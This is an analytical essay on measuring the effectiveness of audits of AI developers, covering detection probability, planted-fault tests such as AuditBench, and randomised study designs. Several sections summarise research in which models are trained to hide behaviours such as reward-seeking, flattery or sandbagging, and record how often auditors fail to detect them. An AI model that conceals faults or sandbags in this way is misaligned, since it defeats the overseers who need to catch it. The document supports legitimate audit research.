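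The 40 findings could still matter. The checklists called for documents where observation and interviews could not show whether a protection was adequate, so a missing document might mean a missing protection. But it might also mean only that someone forgot to file a form, and the total does not distinguish the two.

Suppose one auditor of the imagined developer reports 30 missing documents, each with a 0.01% chance per year of contributing to a serious incident. Another reports two hidden faults, each with a 2% chance. The developer finds all 30 documents but repairs only one of the two faults. The first audit has 15 times as many findings and a perfect repair rate, but it avoids an average of 30 × 0.0001 = 0.003 incidents a year, while the second avoids 0.02, almost seven times as many.

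Weighting findings by severity helps if someone sets the scale before the audit. Otherwise an auditor can call a minor problem serious to look useful, or a company that wants to look safe can press the auditor to play down a serious one. METR defined each level of its scale by how much the issue affects the report's conclusion, so readers at least know what a rating means.

No weighting of the findings can capture deterrence, because deterrence leaves fewer faults to find. If the prospect of audits keeps the imagined developer's hidden faults at 20 instead of 25, the auditor has fewer to report, and the audit looks less useful even though that prospect prevented five faults.

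Preparing for a visit has the same effect. If staff fix 4 of the 20 faults after hearing that an auditor is coming, her report will be a fifth shorter on average, although the developer ends up with fewer faults. Dated repair records would show that staff fixed faults faster after the announcement, and part of that speed-up could reasonably be credited to the audit. But the records would leave out the weekly log reviews that staff kept doing because they expected an auditor to ask about them.

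## How can an auditor's power to find serious faults be tested, and what is a clean report then worth?

A clean report is one that finds no serious fault. How much it should reassure anyone depends on the auditor's detection probability, the chance that she finds a given fault if it is there. She cannot learn this probability from her past reports, because nobody tells her about most of the faults she missed. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many she finds.

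### Reading a clean report

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the imagined developer has a grave fault, and that the auditor never reports a grave fault that does not exist. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* is the detection probability, Bayes' rule gives the chance that there is a fault despite a clean report:

*p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

For an auditor who finds such faults 30% of the time, this is 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or 7.2%. For one who finds them 90% of the time, it is 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or 1.1%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 developers, 100 of which have a grave fault.

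| Detection probability | Clean reports | Clean reports that are wrong | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 0.6 | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

The auditor with a detection probability of 0.3 gives clean reports to 97% of developers, and the one with 0.9 gives them to 91%. A long run of clean reports is therefore weak evidence of skill, since an auditor who checked nothing could produce the same run.

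An auditor may also find a fault and not report it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, treats finding and reporting as separate steps. Its model assumes that auditors at the lowest of its three grades of independence report 60% of what they find. This figure was not measured, but it illustrates how much independence could matter. An auditor who finds 90% of grave faults and reports 60% of those will report 54% of grave faults overall. Her clean report leaves a 4.9% chance of a grave fault, compared with 1.1% if she reported every one she found.

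The protocol's model leaves out false alarms, so an auditor could score perfectly on it by flagging every developer. Suppose the auditor with a detection probability of 0.3 also reports a serious fault at 10% of the developers that have none. Among the 1,000 developers, she raises 30 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only a quarter of her alarms are right. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a fault also rises slightly, to 8.0%, because she now gives fewer clean reports to sound developers.

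### When an audit is worth its price

An audit can also be judged by the decisions it changes. Its value of information is what those changed decisions save, less the cost of false alarms and of the audit itself. Suppose the imagined developer is about to release a model. A grave fault would cause $500 million of damage, and delaying the release to find and repair the fault would cost $100 million. The audit costs $5 million, as before. If there is a 10% chance of a fault, the expected damage is $50 million, so without an audit the developer would release the model. If it delays whenever the auditor reports a grave fault, and the delay always leads to a repair, then

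*value = p × d × (damage − cost of delay) − (1 − p) × f × cost of delay − cost of audit*

where *f* is the chance of a false alarm when there is no fault.

| Detection probability | Chance of a false alarm | Saved by repairing real faults | Lost to needless delays | Value after paying for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | $12 million | 0 | $7 million |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | $12 million | $9 million | −$2 million |
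| 0.9 | 0 | $36 million | 0 | $31 million |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $36 million | $9 million | $22 million |

If the auditor has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, she needs at least a 35% chance of detecting a serious fault for the audit to pay for itself. A cheap way to check alarms before delaying a release would help her almost as much as finding more faults. If the developer would release the model regardless of her report, it would simply lose the $5 million.

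In this example, a clean report does not change the decision, because the developer would have released the model anyway. It can change the decision when the developer would otherwise wait. Suppose the chance of a fault is 30%, so the expected damage of $150 million exceeds the cost of delay and the developer plans to wait. A clean report from an auditor with a detection probability of 0.3 leaves a 23% chance of a fault and expected damage of $115 million, so the developer should still wait and has wasted the money spent on the audit. With a detection probability of 0.9 and no false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to 4%, and the developer can release the model. On average, this second audit saves $53 million after its own cost.

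These figures leave out deterrence and the repair of smaller faults, so an audit could be worthwhile even if it changed no release decision. They still show why a buyer should want to know an auditor's detection probability before paying her.

### Planting faults on purpose

One team plants faults in a system and records where they are. Another team then searches for them without seeing the record. The share it finds is an estimate of its detection probability. If the test also includes systems with no planted faults, it can measure false alarms too.

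Marks and colleagues introduced this method for hidden aims in language models in 2025, calling it an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, rather than what users wanted, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams discovered the hidden aim. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This fits the idea that access matters, but the teams may also have differed in skill. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

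More attempts would narrow that range, but people who have learnt the answer cannot play the same game again, and there are few experts to recruit. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. A single agent solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

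Even a test with many planted faults gives only a rough estimate of an auditor's detection probability. If she finds 6 of 20, that probability could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. If the prior chance of a grave fault is 10%, her clean report would lower it to between 5% and 9%. If she found all 20, her detection probability could still be as low as 86%.

A recent audit of medical prediction models shows why researchers should count false alarms too. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited the eight originals and 24 flawed copies three times each. It had access only to their predictions, and nobody told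 it that some models had planted flaws. The researchers had fixed the scoring rules and the list of flaws before the first audit.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models, or 96%. It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital would have had a lot to sort through, with about 11 checkable reports per audit. A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so a high score on familiar flaws may require little general skill.

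### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in early 2026 to test auditing methods on many models instead of one. It contains 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one type of model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

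The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learnt it from 3,000 sample conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learnt it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI model had shown the behaviour.

At first, about 51% of the tested responses from models trained on documents contained confessions of the behaviour, compared with about 9% from those trained on conversations, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers therefore trained the models to conceal the behaviour, using two methods. The gentler method showed a model only answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stricter one also showed it confessions as answers to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training secrecy produced 56 models.

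The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. They compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
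| Chat, and a helper model that gave the target many scraps of plain text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that got the target to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote the opening words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
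| Chat, and a tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques made almost no difference until a helper model applied them on a large scale. On its own, the agent did not try the plain-text technique in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Some tools made the agent perform worse. The honesty tool often led models to admit to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. With Petri's summaries, the agent found a model's hidden concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone, because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring. An auditor's list of tools is therefore a poor guide to how likely she is to detect a fault.

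How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the gentler secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stricter secrecy training. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it on models with the stricter training.

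If these rates applied to a real audit with a 10% prior chance of a serious fault, a clean report would lower that chance to 5.1% for the easiest group of models and 8.0% for the hardest. An auditor who had practised only on the easiest models would therefore trust her clean reports too much.

The agent's success rates were probably higher because it knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find, and a developer would soon stop listening to her if nine in ten of her warnings were wrong. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent or a skilled person with more time might find more.

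### Access, data and computing power

The detection probability also depends on what the developer lets the auditor see and how much work she can do. A test with full access will overestimate what she can find with only a chat window. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), some models hid their abilities by imitating a weaker model, and methods that used only the models' answers could not expose them.

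Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can make up for another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of the inside of a model the auditor could see, how many of its responses she received, and how large her own network was, as a measure of computing power. They did this for three tasks:

- Estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for the auditor to examine.
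- Detecting manipulation, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This task used 1,500 small models.
- Detecting lies by four large language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

For the fairness task, they measured the average error of the auditor's estimate. For the other two, they measured the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen lie or manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

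| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 for larger auditors | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulation | Raised the score from 0.50 by about 0.19 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies | The first internal layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | Added at most 0.035 |

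A fairness gap is an average of a model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs needs little else. But in the manipulation task, the developer chose a plausible-looking substitute answer, and an auditor who saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance, however many answers she had.

In lie detection, more transcripts could partly replace access to the model's internal activity. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90 on average. She scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. A developer that refuses internal access could therefore offer thirty times as many transcripts, and the auditor would lose little on this task, though she would still miss the best result. How well transcripts made up for the lack of access varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the average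 score ranged from 0.78 on the Mistral model to 0.91 on the Gemma model.

The most important result for judging a clean report is that the auditors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With all the data and access, they scored 0.99 on average on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, they did no better than chance for two of the models. More data often slightly worsened results on new kinds, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the auditors became more specialised in the lies they knew.

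Goyal and colleagues warn that three tasks cannot represent auditing in general. Two used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, and the third used lies that other researchers had already labelled. The auditors also learnt from examples with known answers, which someone looking for an unknown fault in a company does not have. The exact exchange rates are therefore unlikely to hold for an embedded evaluator. But before agreeing on terms, a developer and an auditor could use the same approach to find out which refusals would reduce detection the most.

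### Repeat audits and proficiency tests

A second team can check the first by auditing the same systems without seeing its report. In Gujarat, unannounced repeat measurements tested whether pollution auditors had been honest, and a repeat audit of an AI developer could also test whether the first team was skilled. If the second team confirmed 10 serious faults and the first had reported 3 of them, the first team's chance of detecting a serious fault would be roughly 30%. Like capture-recapture, this method misses faults that neither team can see. It also works badly at a safe organisation, where there may be no serious faults to find. Researchers would therefore have to combine the results of many repeat audits.

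Repeating an audit also makes a clean result more convincing, but less so if the teams miss the same kinds of fault. Two independent teams, each with a detection probability of 0.3, would together find 51% of grave faults. If both wrote clean reports, the chance of a grave fault would fall from 10% to 5.2%. But suppose that half of all grave faults are of a kind neither team can find, and that each team finds 60% of the others. Each team's overall detection probability is still 0.3, but two clean reports now leave a 6.1% chance of a grave fault. Even clean reports from a hundred such teams would leave a chance of about 5.3%.

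Some faults seem to be hard for everyone to find. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors fully identified 17% of planted faults in research records, and that 16 of the 33 faults went entirely undetected. With half marks for partial answers, one audit scored 21.9% on average and the better of two scored 33.9%. If every fault had been equally easy to find, two independent audits would have scored about 39%.

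Medical and chemical laboratories take regular proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with the known or agreed value. Because staff may take extra care with a sample they recognise as a test, some organisers disguise it as ordinary work. A laboratory that does badly has to find out why, and may lose its accreditation if it keeps failing.

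A similar test for AI auditors could use a mock developer with its own models, logs, access permissions and safety policies. The organiser would plant faults in some copies and leave others clean, then give each audit team the access and time it would have in a real audit. The organiser would need new faults for every round. Sheshadri and colleagues have published AuditBench's models and training data, which helps research but also lets any auditor practise on them before a test.

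Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with several levels of certificate, plus endorsements for specialities. The lowest level would establish basic competence in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics. Proficiency tests in each speciality could add evidence of what certified auditors find.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults could be unrealistically easy to find, because researchers train them into a model in a short burst, while a natural fault may develop gradually as the model learns many things at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects. They compared each model's internal activity before and after this training, using text unrelated to the subject. An AI agent given these comparisons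 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without them managed 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

The broader training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training removed most of them. So an auditor who did well in a test by reading these traces might find nothing in a model whose fault developed naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their own models may be easier to audit for this reason.

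AuditBench also had a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers searched 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for unexpected behaviour and found that in a fifth of them the model had carried on after its answer and invented the user's reply. They traced this to a mistake in the data for the stricter secrecy training, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the original test, an auditor would have scored nothing for reporting the invented replies, because they were not the hidden behaviour on the list. Organisers should therefore have someone check unexpected findings instead of counting them all as false alarms.

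Another objection is that these tests examine models, while many dangerous faults are in organisations. Suppose 5 of the imagined developer's 20 hidden faults concern how its models behave, and the other 15 concern problems such as neglected log reviews and old access permissions. An auditor who finds 90% of the model faults and 10% of the rest would find, on average, 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 faults, or 30% of the total. A test with planted model behaviours would measure only the 90%. A mock developer could be used to test for some of the organisational faults, but a staff that has slowly become careless or is afraid to speak up would be hard to imitate.

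Even an unrealistic test can expose a weak auditor. If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, an auditor who finds only 30% of the planted faults will find at most 30% of the natural ones. If the chance of a grave fault was 10% before the audit, it is then still at least 7.2% after a clean report. This reasoning fails if the planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. They may be, because researchers trained AuditBench's models to keep secrets, while nobody is deliberately hiding a natural fault such as an old access permission. Organisers can deal with this by including some faults that any competent auditor should find, so that missing them is a sign of weakness. Finding every planted fault shows only that a team can find faults like the ones in the test.

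An auditor can make her clean report more useful by stating her test results for each kind of fault. Suppose the 10% chance of a grave fault consists of a 6% chance of a dangerous behaviour in a model, which she finds 90% of the time, and a 4% chance of a failure in the developer's monitoring, which she does not know how to look for. After a clean report, the total chance of a grave fault is 4.9%, and almost nine-tenths of that is the chance of a monitoring failure. The developer should then hire someone who can examine its monitoring, even though another audit of its models would be more likely to end in a clean report.

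## How could audits of AI developers be arranged so that their effect can be measured?

Planted faults can show how well an auditor searches, but researchers need to compare audited and unaudited work that is otherwise alike to find out how much audits change. The literature on AI audits offers little help with this. *AI auditing* (2024) notes that an audit's impact is rarely obvious when the audit comes out, and found only a few works that question how effective audits are. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out who should audit AI, but state that they did not measure how effective the regimes were.

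### What existing proposals would let researchers measure

Brundage and colleagues describe their four assurance levels by how long an audit takes, what the auditors see and what they could still miss. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
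| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks |

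Researchers could use these labels to sort audits by depth. Otherwise, a study that pooled three-week tests with two-year investigations might report an average that describes neither. But the table contains only expectations, so someone would still have to measure how often an audit at each level finds a given fault.

The same paper proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to support studies of whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

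Evidence from other fields suggests that it is worth checking whether auditors agree. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. An overseer could therefore measure the quality of audits and perhaps improve it. But auditors who agree may all have missed the same problem, and a company may ignore even an excellent audit.

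Raji and colleagues also propose an oversight board, along with a national system for reporting incidents and a registry of audit results. Researchers could link the incident reports to the registry and see whether people report fewer incidents involving audited systems. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to measuring harm, but regulators would use the reports to decide whom to audit, so audited systems would start with worse records. People also differ in how readily they report incidents. Raji and colleagues note that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about street conditions, and want any reporting system to adjust for such differences.

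The third proposal is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and have no other significant business with the company.
- Companies admit several organisations with different expertise.
- Evaluators can be open about their methods, access and findings.
- Companies do not retaliate against them.
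- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees.

The letter's most useful recommendations for a researcher are that companies should encourage evaluators to share their disagreements, both with each other and with staff, and that the redaction process should be time-limited and restricted to a few grounds, such as security and privacy. A published disagreement with staff is some evidence that the evaluator added something. But the letter does not mention a baseline or a comparison group. It also asks all frontier developers to admit evaluators, and if they all did so at once, researchers would have no developer without evaluators for comparison.

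Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations, the Forum lists five conditions, and Raji and colleagues make their own proposals, but none of these is a plan to measure whether audits reduce harm.

### Designs from other fields

Researchers would have to bring in most of the necessary designs from elsewhere.

| Design | Where it comes from | What it assumes | Weakness with few developers |
|---|---|---|---|
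| Choose at random which safety claims, training runs or releases to audit | Trials of inspections; Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs, but to catch omissions | Auditing one item does not affect the others | Runs and releases are few, and many claims are vague |
| Start audits in random order | Medical trials | Nobody improves just because their turn is near | Serious incidents are too rare to show a pattern |
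| Choose at random how deep each audit goes | Medical trials of different doses; the levels come from Brundage and colleagues | Shallow audits do not benefit from deep ones | The difference is small, so it takes many audits to detect |
| Compare developers just above and below a legal threshold | Economics | Developers cannot choose their side | Perhaps two or three are near the threshold |
| Compare the periods before and after audits start | Studies of hospitals and schools | Nothing else changes at that time | All developers may start together |

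The most practical approach is to pick at random which of a developer's safety claims to audit, then compare them with the claims that weren't audited. A developer has only one safety record, but it makes many safety claims, such as "our monitor checks every agent log". Comparing claims within one company also prevents differences between careful and careless companies from skewing the result.

A neutral person lists the developer's claims that are specific enough to be wrong. A developer with an internal audit department might already have much of this list. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audit plans that name the systems, processes and decisions due for review. The neutral person then draws half the claims for audit. Six months later, a panel that does not know which claims were audited decides which of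 the listed claims the developer has materially corrected. A correction is material if it would matter to someone relying on the claim.

Suppose the developer corrects 15% of unaudited claims and 40% of audited ones. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of claims needed in each group is approximately

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This gives 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0625, or about 46. A study of serious incidents would need about 1,200 organisation-years per group to detect the imagined audit's effect. The number of claims rises quickly if the audit does less.

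| Corrected without an audit | Corrected with an audit | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | 46 |
| 15% | 30% | 118 |
| 15% | 25% | 247 |

Finding enough claims could be difficult. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims about how well their safeguards work are often vague. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research's project at OpenAI covers only four broad claims, which Apollo will assess in two stages. If a lottery had decided which two came first, only six draws would have been possible, so even a perfect result would have had a 1 in 6 chance of arising by luck. Researchers would need to break such claims into smaller ones, for instance one for each training run or monitor.

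Drawing whole releases is easier to organise than drawing single claims, but it is less efficient because claims about the same release tend to be right or wrong together. With ten claims per release and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the study needs 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9 times as many claims, or about 88 claims from nine releases in each group. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, so one developer would need about five and a half years to produce 18 releases, by which time its models would have changed completely.

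A lottery among claims also misses part of the audit's effect. Engineers who repair one monitor after an audit may check the others, which would make the audited and unaudited claims more alike. Staff may also take more care with every claim because they know any of them could be audited. To measure this deterrence, the developer could randomly assign teams to be told that either 10% or 50% of their claims will be audited. Researchers would then compare only the teams' unaudited claims.

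### From corrections to harm

Correcting a claim is a step towards less harm, but it is not a measure of harm. Suppose a developer claims that a monitor checks every log, but it skips some. The developer can correct the claim by repairing the monitor or by changing "every log" to "most logs". The second correction helps a reader who relies on the claim, but the monitor still skips the same logs. The panel should count the two kinds of correction separately.

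In the example, auditing 46 claims produces 11.5 more corrections than leaving them unaudited. Suppose four in five of these only change the wording and the remaining 2.3 repair faults. On the usual assumption that each fault has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious incident, the audit prevents 0.023 incidents a year, or one every 43 years. The lottery does not test that assumption.

A corrected test result may also predict poorly what happens outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are very informative beyond the specific settings in which evaluators test a model. An auditor could therefore correct every number in a report without making the report much better at predicting an incident.

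Researchers can measure something closer to harm by having a separate team search both groups at the end for remaining errors, including those the first auditor missed. Suppose 60% of claims contained an error at the start, and after corrections 45% of the unaudited claims and 20% of the audited ones are still wrong. If the second team finds three in five of these errors, it will report errors in 27% and 12% of claims. Detecting that difference takes about 106 claims per group, more than twice as many as counting corrections requires. The extra work is probably worthwhile, because a developer cannot do well on this measure by rewording claims that were already right.

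### Random order and random depth

Embedded evaluators cannot examine every part of a company at once, so most have to wait. A developer could run an experiment by dividing its safety work among twelve teams, drawing lots for their order and letting the evaluators start with a new team each month. In any month, researchers could compare the teams already audited with those still waiting. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

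Teams should learn their audit date only shortly beforehand, or they will prepare for it and the comparison will understate the audit's effect. The design also cannot show much about lasting effects, because after a year no unaudited teams remain for comparison.

Regulators could also draw lots to decide the order in which AI developers start audits. Six developers can start one at a time in 720 orders, so the order of improvement would rarely match the order of audits exactly by chance. If they start in two waves of three, there are only 20 possible draws. Serious incidents would still be too rare to show an effect, so the study would have to count near-misses or search for hidden faults.

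A developer that does not want to leave any claim unaudited can randomize the depth of review instead. Every claim gets a basic review, and those chosen by lottery get a deeper one. If basic reviews lead to corrections in 30% of claims and deep reviews in 40%, the study needs about 353 claims per group to detect the difference. It would measure only what the extra depth adds.

This is still useful to a buyer. For the imagined developer, the full audit avoids 0.016 more incidents a year than a shallow audit with a detection probability of 0.2. If the shallow audit is at the first assurance level and the full audit is at the second, the full audit costs at least $400,000 to $700,000 more. At that price difference, it pays for itself if the average serious incident does more than about $25 million to $44 million of damage. A lottery could replace the assumed difference in detection with a measured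 one.

Raji and colleagues warn that the features of an audit may interact. For example, access might help only if the auditor is also independent. Anthropic could test this because it funds Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide, while METR takes no payment from AI companies. It could randomly assign each claim to one of these two evaluators, with either more or less access, to create four groups. Accenture and METR also differ in skill, so a difference between their results would not prove that payment was the cause, and it would be better to use several paid and several unpaid evaluators.

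### Thresholds and start dates

If a law requires audits only of developers above a certain size, researchers could compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it, as Johnson did with workplace fines. Unlike the employers in his study, AI developers will know the threshold and could keep a training run just below it. Other duties may begin at the same size, which would make it impossible to isolate the effect of the audits.

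Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to move such thresholds as the technology changes. Each move would bring in new developers and allow another small comparison, if researchers had already collected the same data on them.

Comparing outcomes before and after audits start works best when organisations start at different times. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods. Because the inspections took place on many different dates, a general event, such as a new cleaning campaign, is less likely to explain the result. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, annual audits begin in 2028 for every developer it covers. If incidents fell that year, a new generation of models or a change in federal policy could be the reason. The state could reduce this problem by randomly assigning the month when each developer's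 first audit is due.

Researchers can also test whether an overseer improves audits by comparing auditors inside and outside its legal reach. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. If one country sets up an overseer for AI auditors and another does not, researchers could use planted faults to compare the auditors' work in the two countries.

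### What to record before the first audit

None of these designs can make up for a missing baseline. Before auditors arrive, the developer should record:

- How it defines incidents and near-misses, with the exact search it uses to count near-misses. Brundage and colleagues sort risks into misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. These categories covered every case of serious harm from frontier AI among the latest 300 in the AI Incident Database, so they are a reasonable place to start.
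- How much people and agents use its models. If near-misses rise from 4 to 6 a year while agent use doubles, the rate per use has fallen by a quarter.
- Which faults it already knows about, in a sealed list with planned repair dates.
- What it spends on its own safety work, and how many people do it. A developer that cuts its internal team when auditors arrive could make a good audit look useless, and one that doubles the team could make a useless audit look good.

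Much of the data needed may already exist. Gomez and colleagues list incident records, internal test results and monitoring logs among the sources an internal auditor could use. Someone outside the company should hold a dated copy of these records. The researchers should register their main question, measure and criterion for success before they see any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for evaluations.

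A short baseline is of limited use. The imagined developer has 4 near-misses a year, but a count of 4 in a single year is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 10 a year. Developers that have not yet let evaluators in should start recording near-misses now, rather than in the month before the first visit.

### Ethics, gaming and redaction

The most serious objection is that a lottery might leave a dangerous system unaudited when an auditor could have found the fault. This objection is strong if there are enough auditors for every system, but when there are too few, some systems will go unaudited anyway, and the lottery only changes how the developer chooses which ones.

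Choosing claims at random keeps an experienced auditor from looking first where she expects trouble. A compromise is to let her pick some claims and draw lots for the rest. Suppose she has time to audit 50 claims out of 100. She picks the 20 that worry her most, and a lottery chooses 30 of the other 80. If audits raise the share of corrected claims from 15% to 40%, comparing those 30 with the 50 unaudited claims would have about 68% power to detect the difference. A second round of the same size would raise the power to 93%. The result would apply only to claims that did not worry her at the start, which are the relevant ones for an organisation that people already consider safe. Any claim that comes under suspicion during the study should be audited at once, but researchers should still count it in the group the lottery assigned it to.

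Developers may also steer towards whatever the researchers measure. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to meet a target will work on the target instead of what it stands for. A developer could write claims too vague to be wrong so that it gets few corrections, or leave in easy mistakes for the auditor to find so that it looks responsive. Fixing the list of claims before the lottery and having a separate team do the final search both prevent some of this. It would also help if nobody used the number of corrections to grade the developer.

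Redaction could hide the data that a study needs. Suppose the developer corrects 18 of 46 audited claims and 7 of 46 unaudited ones. If it redacts 8 of the 18, readers see 10 corrections against 7 and may conclude that the audits had almost no effect. If the report lists 8 outcomes as missing, readers can work out that the developer corrected between 22% and 39% of the audited claims.

The study needs very little confidential detail. For each claim, researchers have to know whether the lottery chose it, whether the developer corrected it, whether the correction changed a system or only the wording, and how serious the error was. A developer could agree in advance to release these four facts without describing the claim. The unredacted reports could go to an overseer, which would check the totals.

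Copying one rule from financial auditing would make the effect of AI audits harder to measure. The PCAOB does not publish certain defects it finds at audit firms if the firms fix them within 12 months. Raji and colleagues mention this rule as a way to balance openness with confidentiality, and it gives firms a good reason to act quickly, but it also keeps successful repairs out of the public record. An AI registry with the same rule should at least publish how many defects it withheld and how long each took to fix.
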